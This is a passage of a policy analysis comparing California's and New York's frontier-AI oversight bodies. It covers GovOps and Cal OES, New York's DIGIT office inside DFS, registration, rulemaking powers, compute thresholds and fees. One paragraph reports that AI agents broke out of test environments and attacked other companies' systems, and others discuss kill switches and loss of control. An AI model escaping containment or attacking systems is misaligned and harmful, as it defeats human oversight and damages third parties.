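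Existing agencies are also faster and cheaper to use, though this is an inference from how the two California bills worked. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, while the board proposed in 2024 would have needed fifteen months just to seat its members. An existing agency also already has offices, lawyers and a payroll.

It is less clear that using existing agencies reduced opposition. Anthropic had wanted SB 1047's regulatory division removed, and it supported SB 53. But SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and yearly audits, so the choice of agencies may have made little difference. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed SB 53.

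The most serious objection to California's arrangement is that nobody has the job of checking whether developers do what they promise. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that California still did not require independent AI audits and that this gap was becoming more significant. It attributed the gap to the lack of rules on who may conduct an audit and by what standards. The Chamber and its allies had also complained that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent". The shortage of auditors is a reason to build up the profession before making audits compulsory, but it doesn't explain why no state employee should check compliance in the meantime. The new commission proposed in SB 813 would not have checked compliance either, because its role would have been to write standards for auditors.

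### The commission's disappearance

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, apparently without the commission. Sen. Jerry McNerney's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes a voluntary framework directed by GovOps and mentions no commission. Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order directing GovOps to carry out Section 8898.1 of the Government Code, the section that would have created the commission in the July draft. Legislators seem to have again replaced a proposed new body with an existing agency, though their reasons are unclear.

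Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 requires GovOps to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

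The two laws regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois does require it, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. GovOps has nevertheless regained the task of setting requirements for private auditors, and this time it doesn't appear to need a board's approval.

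### The September 2026 order

By the time Newsom signed these bills, a series of incidents had changed the politics of the issue. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gives GovOps until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for independent verification organizations. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, seems to bring the registry of auditors forward by thirteen months.

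The order also told GovOps to consult Cal OES and outside experts and to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. Newsom asked about four in particular:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
- having such organizations verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing regularly that it works
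- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control

Some of these ideas, including the kill switch, come from the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang points out. The question about incidents revisits a more recent decision about SB 53. The bill's July 2025 draft covered any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property, but the September amendments limited both to incidents that caused death or injury.

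The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Newsom had again turned to a temporary group of advisers for expertise that no permanent state body was set up to provide.

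The results came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), GovOps recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In the same announcement, Newsom accused the federal government of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. SB 53, which he had signed a year earlier, also lets developers write the safety procedures they must follow.

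California has so far relied on existing agencies, though it has given the newer tasks to GovOps rather than Cal OES. The November proposals would make that approach much harder to sustain. An agency that can order a company to shut down a model needs people who can judge within hours whether the danger is real, and neither GovOps nor Cal OES was set up to do that. The announcement's summary of the proposals gives this power to "the state" without naming an agency, and the Legislature would have to pass a law to create it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so both of the order's remaining deadlines will fall to his successor, who could cancel the order.

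## Why did New York put its AI office inside a financial regulator?

Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have said publicly why she chose the Department of Financial Services (DFS) to house New York's AI office. The bill the legislature sent her did not mention the department or create an office. The most likely explanation is that the final law requires someone to register companies, bill them and write rules for them, and DFS already did this for banks, insurers and virtual-currency firms.

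### The bill the legislature passed

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). The text on the New York State Senate's website assigned oversight to two existing bodies, the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters and terrorism. That version defined a "large developer" as any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Each large developer would have had to send both bodies a redacted copy of its safety protocol and, on request, show them a fuller copy that left out only what federal law required it to withhold. It would also have had to report any safety incident to both bodies within 72 hours.

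Neither body could have written rules, and developers would not have had to register. The bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of misuse or autonomous crime. But no official would have reviewed a model before its release. The Attorney General would have had to find out about the danger and go to court.

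The division is roughly New York's counterpart to Cal OES, so New York's legislature had started with nearly the same two agencies that California chose three months later.

### Hochul's deal

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after passing it. She signed it ten days later, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The firm's earlier analysis, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), reproduces the terms of the deal from her signing memo. They include "a new office to receive these reports and help facilitate transparency and safety", but do not name a department to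 house it.

Hochul had pressed the sponsors to bring their bill closer to SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that she gave no public reason and suggests that California's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Her preference for that approach may well explain the wording of the final law, but not the office, because SB 53 did not create one. If Hochul had only wanted to copy California, she could have left the incident reports with the emergency agency already in the bill.

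Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026. A week later, Hochul proposed DIGIT in her annual State of the State address. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported that morning that DFS would house it.

Her proposal covered much more than frontier models. The National Law Review describes an office that would coordinate the state's work on online safety and technology, in line with recent laws on social media, chatbots, AI-generated performers and algorithmic pricing (using software to set prices). The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) says the office was also to ensure "consistent enforcement" of the rules that protect New Yorkers online.

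The chapter amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March gives the office a much smaller job, implementing the RAISE Act. The act's definition of the office does not use the name DIGIT, and any authority over chatbots or pricing will have to come from other laws. Still, the January plan helps explain the choice of DFS, which has dealt for years with consumer-protection problems such as unfair pricing and misleading sales in insurance and lending. An office concerned only with catastrophes might have fitted better in the emergency agency.

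| Task | Bill passed in June 2025 | Chapter amendment, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving incident reports | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Receiving safety protocols or frameworks | Attorney General and the division, besides publication | Nobody at first; developers publish them |
| Receiving internal-use summaries | Nobody | DIGIT |
| Registering developers | Nobody | DIGIT |
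| Writing rules | Nobody | DIGIT |
| Going to court | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A wish for control could explain why Hochul moved the reports away from the separately elected Attorney General, but not why she chose DFS over the emergency agency, since both agencies answer to the governor. The new tasks in the table are a better clue to that choice, because DFS registers private companies and writes rules for them daily, while such work is a much smaller part of an emergency agency's job.

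### What DFS brings to the job

New York created DFS in 2011, after the financial crisis, by merging its banking and insurance departments. The closest precedent for its new role is the "BitLicense", a license for virtual-currency businesses that the department introduced in 2015. DFS had to learn an unfamiliar technology and work out how to supervise a young industry with few settled practices. It wrote its own regulations without waiting for the legislature to pass a law on virtual currency.

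DFS's cybersecurity regulation, in force since 2017, is probably more relevant to AI developers. It requires financial firms to run a security program, put a named officer in charge of it and report serious incidents to the department within 72 hours. DWT says DFS has been a leader in the field for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. Theft of a model's weights is partly a computer-security problem, so some of this experience should carry over. The RAISE Act's matching 72-hour deadline for incident reports is not evidence of DFS's influence, because it was already in the June 2025 bill, which would have sent the reports elsewhere.

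In 2024 DFS also issued guidance on how insurers can avoid unfair discrimination when they use AI to set prices or choose customers, and on how its cybersecurity rules apply to threats such as deepfakes. This is its weakest qualification for the new job, because the guidance concerns financial firms that use AI or face attacks from people who use it. It does not require anyone to judge whether a new model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

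The department's computer systems are also an advantage, though a limited one. In March 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported the launch of DFS Connect, a portal for the department's dealings with companies and consumers. Adrienne Harris, then the superintendent, pointed to three years of investment in staff and technology. But the portal was to replace "outdated, fragmented systems" over the following three years, so DFS will still be partway through that work when the RAISE Act takes effect.

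Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that states could use an existing secure platform for financial regulation to share confidential reports on risks from models that developers run internally. Some of the worst risks may arise before a model reaches the public, because the models developers run internally are often stronger and sometimes have fewer safeguards. New York and California will both receive summaries about internal use, so a way to compare them could be quite valuable. As a financial regulator, DFS is a natural body to set this up.

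### Objections to the choice

Hochul's choice of department seems to have caused little public argument. She and the White House have criticized each other's approach to AI, but neither argument depends on which department does the work. The White House objects to state AI laws in general, and one of its officials told Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Hochul called President Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

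The office's clearest supporter outside government is Tech:NYC, an industry group for technology companies in New York. Tech:NYC (2026) called DIGIT "forward-thinking" and said it would provide a clear and consistent framework. That is a reason to have one central office, but an office in almost any department could provide such a framework.

The main objections are therefore to the design itself. One is that DFS staff know about solvency, fraud and computer security, which is little help in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen. The emergency agency would have known more about responding to a biological attack. But probably no New York agency employed many people who could evaluate a frontier model in 2025, so the state would have had to hire them wherever it put the office.

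Another objection is that a financial regulator has gained power over companies that may sell no financial products. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the RAISE Act as a significant expansion of the department's authority. The BitLicense also gives developers some reason to worry about how DFS uses its powers. Kraken, a large cryptocurrency exchange, left New York in 2015 rather than apply for the license. A frontier developer would find it harder to leave because the RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in the state, so it might have to cut off its customers there, including the Wall Street banks.

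This objection seems only moderately strong. The department's new authority is limited to the RAISE Act, which does not let it examine developers' operations the way it examines banks'. DFS also already deals with parts of some technology companies, such as Google's payments business, which holds a New York license to transmit money.

One objection is that DIGIT's work could conflict with the rest of the department's. DFS must protect banks and insurers from the same models whose developers will send it confidential reports. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator advised those firms that the launch of a powerful new model may be a reason to update their risk assessments. If an internal-use summary showed that an unreleased model could break into banking software, the department's bank supervisors would want to warn the banks at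 once, while the developer would want the summary to stay secret.

The act requires DIGIT to limit access to reports on internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information", but it does not specify whether these could include a bank supervisor elsewhere in DFS. Sharing the reports with bank supervisors may be useful, since an early warning could prevent a good deal of harm. But developers might write less frankly if they expected their reports to circulate around the department.

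### An office without a board

Section 1420 of the act, as posted on the New York State Senate's website, defines DIGIT as an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent and is responsible for implementing the act. The act creates no board, reserves no posts for experts, and sets no fixed term or qualifications for the office's head. The governor appoints the superintendent with the Senate's consent. Under SB 1047, by contrast, GovOps would have needed a nine-member board to approve its regulations, and legislative leaders would have chosen four of the members.

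New York's legislators oversee DIGIT mainly through the information it reports to them. From January 2028, DIGIT must send a yearly report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of the two committees that handle technology. The report may recommend changes to the act. The legislature can change the law, but it can block a DIGIT regulation only by passing a bill.

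This structure makes decisions quick and responsibility clear, because the superintendent does not need to win over a majority of appointees. It also gives the office little protection from a superintendent who thinks AI risks are exaggerated. The statute requires DIGIT to exist, so the superintendent could not abolish it, but could leave it small and inactive. The first full-time employee, a deputy director, started only in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect.

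### How registration works

The registration system is in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces the section's current text. The system applies only to large frontier developers. Universities doing academic research on AI are exempt, as is Empire AI, a consortium that runs a computing center for researchers in the state.

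A company must register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in New York state", so a developer based in San Francisco has to register if it offers its model to New Yorkers. The $500 million revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year. This is awkward in the first year for companies close to the threshold, because the year that counts will end the night before the law takes effect.

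The company then files a disclosure statement in whatever form DIGIT prescribes. The statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- information about its owners
- a first, second and third contact, with the first responsible for answering to DIGIT and other government bodies

DIGIT may ask for other information, such as a list of a company's frontier models. This list would be useful because outsiders often cannot tell how much computing power went into training a model. Even the basic statement has some value, since a company that files it in effect admits that the law covers it.

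The ownership rules require a private company to name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, it must name only holders of 50% or more. Few listed companies have such a holder, so a developer that went public before filing would disclose far less about who owns it. The drafting is also rough, since the section refers to "such owner" without having mentioned an owner. This suggests that somebody adapted it from another registration law.

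The company must also pay its share of the cost of administering the act. It must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or any of the reported information changes materially. A private company that raises money often could well have to file again when a new investor takes a 5% stake.

DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details, but it need not publish the ownership information. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist might be able to obtain a statement on request, unless an ordinary exception applied.

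A large frontier developer may not operate in New York without a current statement. If it does, or if it files false information, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The fine is too small to force a determined company to comply, but most large companies would probably register to avoid the publicity.

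Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links registration to fines of $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenses. Those are the maximum penalties the Attorney General can seek in court for other breaches of the act, such as failing to report an incident. They also apply to a company that fails to "transmit" a required document. A court might count the disclosure statement as such a document, but the act does not mention the statement by name.

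The clause on daily fines also has a drafting gap. It applies to anyone who develops or runs a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The legislature evidently meant a large developer's frontier model, and a court would probably read it that way, but a company could cite the missing definition to contest a fine.

### Is it a license?

The section resembles a licensing law because it bars large developers from operating until they complete a step that the state controls. But a license usually also requires an official to decide whether the applicant is fit to operate. When a company applies for a BitLicense, DFS investigates its finances, experience and character. It can refuse the application. If it grants the license, it must examine the business at least every two years and can suspend or revoke the license.

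Section 1428 sets no safety test for filing, does not require DIGIT to approve the statement, and gives no grounds for refusing or withdrawing a registration. A developer that files complete paperwork therefore meets the requirement even if its model is dangerous. DIGIT might treat an incomplete statement as not filed, but that would only delay the company until it supplied the missing information. It seems unlikely that DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to add a safety test, because that would turn a duty to disclose into a requirement the legislature did not enact.

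"Registration" therefore describes New York's final law more accurately than "licensing". California's abandoned draft of June 2024, with its auditors' certificates, came closer to licensing. New York's June 2025 bill banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it created no body to apply that standard before release. The final law dropped the standard, although it created a body that could have applied it before release.

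Registration could still become the basis for a license. DIGIT will have a list of companies, a working portal and the power to charge fees, so a later legislature would mainly need to add a test and authorize someone to apply it. Hochul has shown some interest in stronger measures. According to Spangler, she said in September 2026 that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI.

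The state has few ways to stop an unregistered company. The RAISE Act gives DIGIT no power to shut down a model or order a developer out of New York. The Attorney General could probably ask a court for such an order under an older state law against businesses that repeatedly act illegally, because the act leaves existing remedies in place.

### The first registrations

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, giving developers just over seven weeks to file before the act takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company that must register. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies the law covers, but does not say they have filed.

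The press had not identified any registrants by mid-November. DIGIT's duty to publish a list of them takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, so the public may not learn who has registered until then.

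## What rules may each body write?

DIGIT has broader rulemaking power than any California agency has under SB 53, but that power probably covers only what developers must tell the state and the public. Cal OES may write regulations only to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's. California's Department of Technology may only give advice. SB 1047 would have gone further than either enacted law by requiring GovOps to update the bill's scope and audit rules every year.

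### How an agency makes a rule

A regulation binds companies much as a statute does. But an agency needs authority from a statute to adopt a regulation, and the regulation must stay within that statute. For example, if a law requires factories to report accidents, the agency can usually decide what a report must contain, but it can't use that law to close dangerous factories. Both states require agencies to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it.

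In California, the public has at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation. The agency must respond to the comments in writing and send the regulation to the Office of Administrative Law, which has 30 working days to check that the regulation is clear, necessary and within the agency's authority. Approved regulations normally take effect on one of four fixed dates a year. An agency can finish in four or five months if all goes well, but many regulations take most of a year. In an emergency, an agency can adopt a temporary regulation within weeks.

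New York allows 60 days for comments. It has no equivalent of California's legal review office, so a company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers generally has to sue. An emergency regulation in New York takes effect as soon as the agency files it, but lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it.

New York's highest court has been fairly strict with agencies that make major policy choices under a vague mandate. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) it struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly debated such restrictions without agreeing on any. In 2014 it rejected New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks on similar grounds. But in 2022 it upheld a DFS regulation requiring people who sell life insurance and annuities to act in their customers' best interest.

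### What GovOps had to write under SB 1047

The final bill required GovOps to issue three documents by 1 January 2027 and to issue new versions every year:

- regulations on how much computing power makes a model a covered model, with separate thresholds for training a new model and for fine-tuning an existing covered model
- regulations with binding requirements for the private auditors whom developers had to hire
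- guidance for developers on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm

Each needed the approval of the Board of Frontier Models before it could take effect.

The thresholds started at 10^26 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. GovOps could have changed either one, as long as the new definition reflected "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June 2024 draft aimed the definition at models that posed the "greatest risk". The California Legislature changed this to "significant risk" in the final text, which would have made a lower threshold easier to defend.

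GovOps also had to consider similar federal thresholds, the views of interested groups, and the computing power behind covered models that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Covered models are by definition above the threshold, so this last factor left out evidence about dangerous models below it. GovOps could probably have considered that evidence anyway, as a technological development.

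GovOps could not have changed the bill's cost thresholds of $100 million for a new model and $10 million for a fine-tuned one, which would have risen automatically with inflation.

The audit regulations would have had to protect the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. GovOps could have decided, for example, whether a firm could audit a developer while also selling it consulting services. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke these regulations would have faced civil penalties.

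The guidance's legal status was less certain. It could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, which sounds binding, but another section only required developers to "consider" it. A developer that ignored the guidance would still have had some trouble persuading a court that it had taken reasonable care. GovOps might also have had to put the guidance through the full public process, because California law treats most general standards an agency issues to carry out a statute as regulations, whatever the agency calls them.

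The guidance and the audit regulations had to be consistent with the US AI Safety Institute's guidance, so the federal government would have had some influence over California's rules. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so GovOps would also have had to work out whether the new center's guidance counted.

### How little SB 53 leaves to agencies

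SB 53's final text, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expressly allows Cal OES to adopt regulations for one purpose, which is to designate federal rules that developers may follow in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. Cal OES must also set up a channel for incident reports, but the act itself lists what a report has to include:

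- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model

Cal OES can design the form, but no clause in the act lets it demand, for example, a model's activity logs or a second report once the developer has found the cause. A court would probably hesitate to infer a general rulemaking power because the Legislature granted one specific power here, although California courts do sometimes find that a statute gives an agency rulemaking power by implication.

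Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it can't change them itself. The definitions should keep up with technology, science and accepted standards, the same general test that SB 1047 set for GovOps. The department must also follow any definition in federal law as far as that fits the act's purposes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the department might also propose tests based on what a model can do, not only on computing power or revenue.

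The department's yearly review does not have to cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the terms that determine what developers must assess and report. In September 2026, Newsom had to use an executive order to request advice on widening the definition of an incident.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The committee's September 2025 analysis says legislators replaced this power with the department's "annual report making scoping recommendations", but gives no reason beyond the wish "to address opposition concerns". Companies may have disliked letting the official who could sue them also decide whether the law covered them, though this is a guess.

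Local governments can't write the missing rules either. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore can't write such rules.

Newsom's September order did not change who may write binding rules, because a governor's order can't give an agency power over private companies that no statute provides. News coverage, including the headline on Kuang's article, nonetheless described him as ordering new AI safety rules. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out that the order only asked experts to consider a shutoff and did not require one. The recommendations that followed in November also need legislation before they can bind anyone. LAist's *Newsom touts an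 AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) covered them.

### Two readings of New York's section 1429

DIGIT's general rulemaking power is in section 1429 of the General Business Law, a two-sentence section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026). One sentence authorizes the office to adopt rules and regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The other says the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that these will facilitate safety and transparency, consistent with the act's purpose. Its examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

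The phrase "may consider" makes it hard to tell how far this power extends, and law firms have not settled the question. DWT describes the power as "broad", while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) states more neutrally that the act grants rulemaking authority to a new office.

On a narrow reading, DIGIT can fill in the details of duties already in the act but can't add new ones, because considering a requirement doesn't mean imposing it. When the legislature wanted to let DIGIT recognize federal rules, it wrote that the office "may adopt regulations", and it could have used the same words here. Under this reading, DIGIT would study possible reporting duties and recommend the good ones to the legislature in its yearly report.

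On a broad reading, DIGIT can impose new reporting and publication duties by regulation. The narrow reading, that DIGIT may only study such duties, leaves the second sentence with almost no purpose, because an office doesn't need a statute's permission to study something. The sentence also requires DIGIT to determine that a new requirement would help, which is a more natural condition for adopting a rule than for studying one. Elsewhere, the act uses "consider" to mean deciding whether to use an existing power. DIGIT must consider sending incident reports to the Attorney General, and the same clause allows it to send them.

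The broad reading seems more persuasive, though a company could make a respectable case for the narrower one. Even the broad reading only allows new requirements "for information". The table shows what DIGIT could probably do under each reading.

| Possible regulation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe how much detail an incident report needs | Yes | Yes |
| Define what it means to describe a safety procedure "in detail" | Yes | Yes |
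| Require a follow-up report after an incident | No | Yes |
| Require developers to send DIGIT their full, unredacted frameworks | No | Probably |
| Require developers to disclose any outside audits and whether they can shut a model down | No | Yes |
| Require an independent audit | No | No |
| Require particular safety measures or the ability to shut a model down | No | No |

DIGIT's power to define "in detail" could matter more than it appears. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles ten subjects, while California only requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. DIGIT could, for instance, require a company to state which test results would lead it to delay a release, though DIGIT could not choose those results. Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, a more specific framework would give the Attorney General clearer commitments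 to enforce.

Unredacted frameworks would be the most useful new information. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the versions they publish, and neither enacted law requires them to send the full version to a state agency. A regulation requiring this would create a confidentiality problem, because the act's exemption from New York's freedom of information law does not cover frameworks. DIGIT would have to rely on that law's ordinary exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

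The phrase "sharing plans and protocols" could mean that developers must share their safety plans, or that they must have plans for sharing information with others. DIGIT could settle the meaning in a regulation.

### Could DIGIT require audits or a kill switch?

A regulation almost certainly could not require developers to use outside evaluators or add a shutdown requirement, because neither duty would implement anything in the act. The act requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to use any, and it has no shutdown requirement.

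The act's history also suggests limits on DIGIT's power to write rules. In June 2025 the legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, then agreed to repeal it. If DIGIT tried to restore the ban by regulation, a developer could cite *Boreali* and argue that the office was making a choice the legislature had already considered and abandoned. DIGIT could reply that safety is one of the act's stated purposes. But the court in *Boreali* struck down the smoking rules despite a similarly general purpose, and the health council had a much wider mandate than DIGIT has.

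New York politicians also seem to be leaving stronger measures for later. *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) reported in September that a new bill would build on the safeguards due to take effect in January. In November, Hochul said AI regulation would feature prominently in her next annual address, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).

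DIGIT has two other powers that don't depend on section 1429. It decides what information a large developer must include in its disclosure statement, so it could ask about computing power or shutdown procedures even if a court adopted the narrow reading. Under the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT must also agree to any departure from the usual three-month schedule for sending internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to tell Cal OES.

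### Accepting federal rules in place of state ones

Cal OES and DIGIT have nearly the same power to designate federal incident-reporting rules. Each may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If it stops meeting these conditions, the agency must revoke the designation.

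A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule declares this to the state. It then satisfies the state's reporting duty by following the federal rule, and a breach of that rule counts as a breach of the state's law. Since a guidance document can be designated, a state attorney general could enforce a standard that is voluntary at the federal level.

New York requires a developer to send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California does not, so if Cal OES designated a federal rule and most developers chose to follow it, the office might receive very few incident reports and have little to put in its yearly summary for the Legislature. Developers would still have to send their internal-use summaries to both states, because a different provision requires them.

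The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought California's power to designate federal law might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. So far there is little to designate, because Congress does not appear to have passed a law requiring AI developers to report such incidents. A 2022 federal law provides for reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it covers only some of the incidents that concern the states and was not written with catastrophic risks from AI models in mind.

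### Regulations so far

Neither DIGIT nor Cal OES appears to have proposed or adopted a regulation under these laws by early December 2026. Cal OES has had its rulemaking power since January 2026 but has no obvious federal rule to use it on.

DIGIT is delayed because section 1429, like the rest of the act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Many New York laws include a clause that lets an agency prepare regulations before the law takes effect, but the RAISE Act's chapter amendment has no such clause. If DIGIT waits until January to publish a proposal, the 60-day comment period will run into March, so its first ordinary regulation is unlikely before the spring. Until then, developers will have to work from the statute and DIGIT's forms.

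### If dangerous models need less computing power

A company could find a more efficient way to train models and use 5 × 10^25 operations, half the current threshold, to build one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. None of the three measures as written would cover this model, so somebody would have to change the threshold to cover it.

| Measure | Who could lower the threshold | Ordinary route | Likely time |
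|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | GovOps, with the board's approval | Proposed regulation, public comment, board vote, legal review | Four months to a year |
| SB 53 | Legislature | Advice from the Department of Technology, then a bill and the governor's signature | About a year |
| RAISE Act | Legislature | Advice from DIGIT, then a bill and the governor's signature | A few months to well over a year |

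SB 1047 looks fastest, because GovOps might have lowered the threshold within weeks by emergency regulation. But that change alone would probably not have brought the company's model under the law, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. If a chip similar to Nvidia's H100, a common processor for training AI, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours of computing, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. The company's model would cost about $70 million, so it would stay outside the law however far GovOps lowered the threshold.

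On these assumptions, GovOps could usefully have lowered the threshold by only about 30%. That margin would have shrunk as computing became cheaper, especially since the $100 million figure rose with inflation. The Legislature would then have had to pass a bill, as it must under SB 53.

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in its first report, due by 1 January 2027. If legislators introduced a bill that winter and passed it by September, it would normally take effect in January 2028. SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect. A bill passed by two-thirds of both houses can take effect as soon as the governor signs it. The Legislature doesn't have to wait for the department's advice, but an industry that opposed SB 53 would have another chance to lobby against any change.

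California offers partial protection in the meantime. A company that has also trained a larger model is still a frontier developer, so employees who work on its most serious risks can warn the Attorney General about the smaller model and keep SB 53's protection against retaliation. The act also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. The RAISE Act has neither provision.

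In New York, DIGIT's first annual report isn't due until January 2028. The legislature could act sooner, and quite fast if its leaders and the governor agreed, but the RAISE Act will take effect more than 18 months after both houses first passed it.

DIGIT could do a little by itself, because the act leaves some doubt about how to count computing power. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The act is less clear about distillation, a common technique in which a larger model produces training data for a smaller one. DIGIT could probably adopt a regulation that counts the larger model's computing toward the smaller model's total, which would bring some smaller models over the threshold. A developer might challenge that regulation as an attempt to rewrite the definition. The regulation also would not cover the company in this example, which found a better way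 to train.

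## Who pays for the oversight?

New York will bill large frontier developers for everything it spends administering the RAISE Act. California pays for SB 53 out of general taxes. SB 1047 originally allowed fees on developers, but legislators removed that power in August 2024, so the Board of Frontier Models would also have depended on taxpayers.

How a regulator is funded affects who can shrink it. An appropriation is a sum the legislature votes an agency from general taxes each year. The agency competes with schools and prisons for that money, and legislators can cut it in a bad budget year. A filing fee is a charge for one piece of work, such as processing a form, so the agency's income depends on how many forms companies file. An industry levy divides an agency's whole cost among the companies it oversees, whether or not they filed anything that year. The RAISE Act calls its levy an "assessment",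 the same word it uses for a developer's study of risks.

### The fees that SB 1047 lost

The first version of SB 1047, which CalMatters published, already let the Frontier Model Division charge fees. Under the California Legislature's July 2024 text, the division could charge developers a fee for submitting their yearly certificates of compliance, and other fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. This came close to an industry levy, because the division could have recovered its whole budget from a few companies. The text had no formula for dividing the cost among them.

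The limit to reasonable costs was probably meant to keep the charge from counting as a tax under California's constitution. A charge generally counts as a tax if it raises more than the cost of regulating those who pay it, and a new tax needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

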